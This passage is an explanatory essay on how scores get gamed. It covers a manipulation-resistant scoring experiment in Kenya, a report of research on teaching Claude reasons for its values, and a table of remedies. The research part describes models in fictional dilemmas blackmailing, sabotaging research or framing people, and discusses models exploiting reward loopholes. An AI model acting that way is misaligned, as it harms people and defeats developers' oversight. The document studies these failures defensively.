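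Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour x, and changing x by d costs a person ½cd². That person will raise x by β/c. If c were the same for everyone, everyone's x would rise by the same amount, and an official could subtract it. The damage comes from differences in c, because x then partly measures how good people are at gaming the rule.

To put numbers on this, let x naturally equal the quantity that the official wants to predict, with a variance of 1. Half of the people can't change x, and the other half raise it by 2β. Once the official has subtracted the average effect, the mean squared error is

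(1 − β)² + β⁴

A rule fitted to natural behaviour has β = 1 and an error of 1, which is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The error is lowest, at 0.29, when β is about 0.59. This rule fits the original data less well, but it gives people less reason to distort their behaviour.

Björkegren and colleagues tried the method on 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks the researchers paid randomly chosen amounts for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to find out how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, or of someone with another trait such as intelligence.

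*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, lists the weights for income. The standard rule added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The new rule still added 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text, because texts are so easy to change.

When the researchers told participants the rule, the standard version performed 23% worse and the new version 9.3% worse (95% interval roughly 1% to 18%). Most people who didn't know the rule guessed badly and tended to change their behaviour in the wrong direction. The experiment shows how to lose less accuracy to gaming, but phone use was a poor measure of income to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation.

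The main expense is the trial that measures how people respond. Predictions may be a cheaper substitute. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from PhDs to online workers, to predict the responses. The costs implied by their predictions were too low but correlated with the measured costs at 0.75.

An AI developer could also run short trials, each rewarding a single part of the score, then audit how much of each rise was real and reduce the weight on the parts that a model can game easily. Two of the assumptions behind such trials hold less well for AI. Kenyan participants responded roughly in proportion to the payment, whereas a model that trains for long enough may fully exploit even a lightly weighted loophole. Gaming also becomes easier as a model becomes more capable, so the results of a trial will soon be out of date. Developers can tell that this has happened when behaviour shifts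 further than the trial results predicted.

### Teaching reasons instead of scoring cases

A worker whose contract mentions only moving boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, because the worker understands why the employer wants the boxes moved. Employers rely heavily on this understanding, and AI developers have begun to test whether training can produce it in AI systems.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on different collections of written examples and measured the size of each collection in tokens, or word fragments.

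| Added training examples | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger collection | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same conduct, since the researchers had removed every case in which the model misbehaved, but in the third row the model also discusses its values and explains its choice. The last collection worked as well as one 28 times its size, even though it contained only conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the model gave advice.

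The results differed more on a separate automated audit, which looked for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the test didn't improve the audit results, while training on the advice produced the best overall result of the models compared. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call training on them risky, because developers lose the test as a warning while most of the problem remains.

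For this remedy to work, the model needs good explanations to learn from. When Claude prepared the advice, it rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. A company that has never worked out what it wants from its coding agent would have no standard to guide the rewriting.

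In the experiments, training on reasons and advice carried over further than training on test-like cases, but it may not carry over far enough. Kutasov and colleagues write that their techniques "are not on their own sufficient for ensuring model alignment", and that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They worked mostly on small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why their methods work, and don't expect them to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. The audit they used is also a proxy that leaves some things out.

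A developer can detect failure by including tests that differ from all the training examples. If misconduct falls on the familiar tests but stays the same on the others, the model has learned the specific cases and not the reasons behind them.

### Matching the remedy to the omission

The right remedy depends on why something is missing and on what people do with the score. Measuring more makes sense when something is hard to observe, but it can't help with something nobody has thought of. In that case, limits on access or on how far the policy can move from the base policy offer some protection. When people disagree about whether an item should count, somebody has to decide, and the remedies only help carry out that decision.

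Someone who only reads a score needs little beyond the first three remedies. A developer who trains on a score will probably need several remedies together, such as restricted access for the agent, a penalty on distance, and audits between rounds that include some unfamiliar tests.

| Remedy | Reason for the omission that it suits | Score only read | Score used to select | Score used to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
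| Measure more | Costly to observe | Yes | Yes, with an audit of the winners | Only if the new grader is hard to fool |
| Use traits that are hard to change | Costly to observe, or not observable yet | Yes, with errors of inclusion and exclusion | Mainly for deciding on safeguards | No, though hard-to-fake measures help |
| Let choices reveal what is hidden | No price, or costly to observe | Yes, if the choices have real consequences | Yes, if candidates face the same choice | Yes, for what the reward later checks |
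| Limit the push on the proxy | Nobody foresaw it | Not needed | Yes, by choosing from fewer candidates | Yes, near the base policy |
| Hold omitted attributes steady | Nobody foresaw it | Not needed | By rejecting candidates that changed them | Yes, where access limits can protect them |
| Revise the reward | Not observable at first, or nobody foresaw it | Not needed | By changing the score before the next choice | Yes, if audits are frequent |
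| Design for the response | Costly to observe, with a proxy that is easy to game | Only if people expect consequences | Yes, if candidates can prepare | Perhaps, with repeated trials |
| Teach reasons | Nobody foresaw it, or no agreed weight | No | No | Yes, with tests unlike the training examples |
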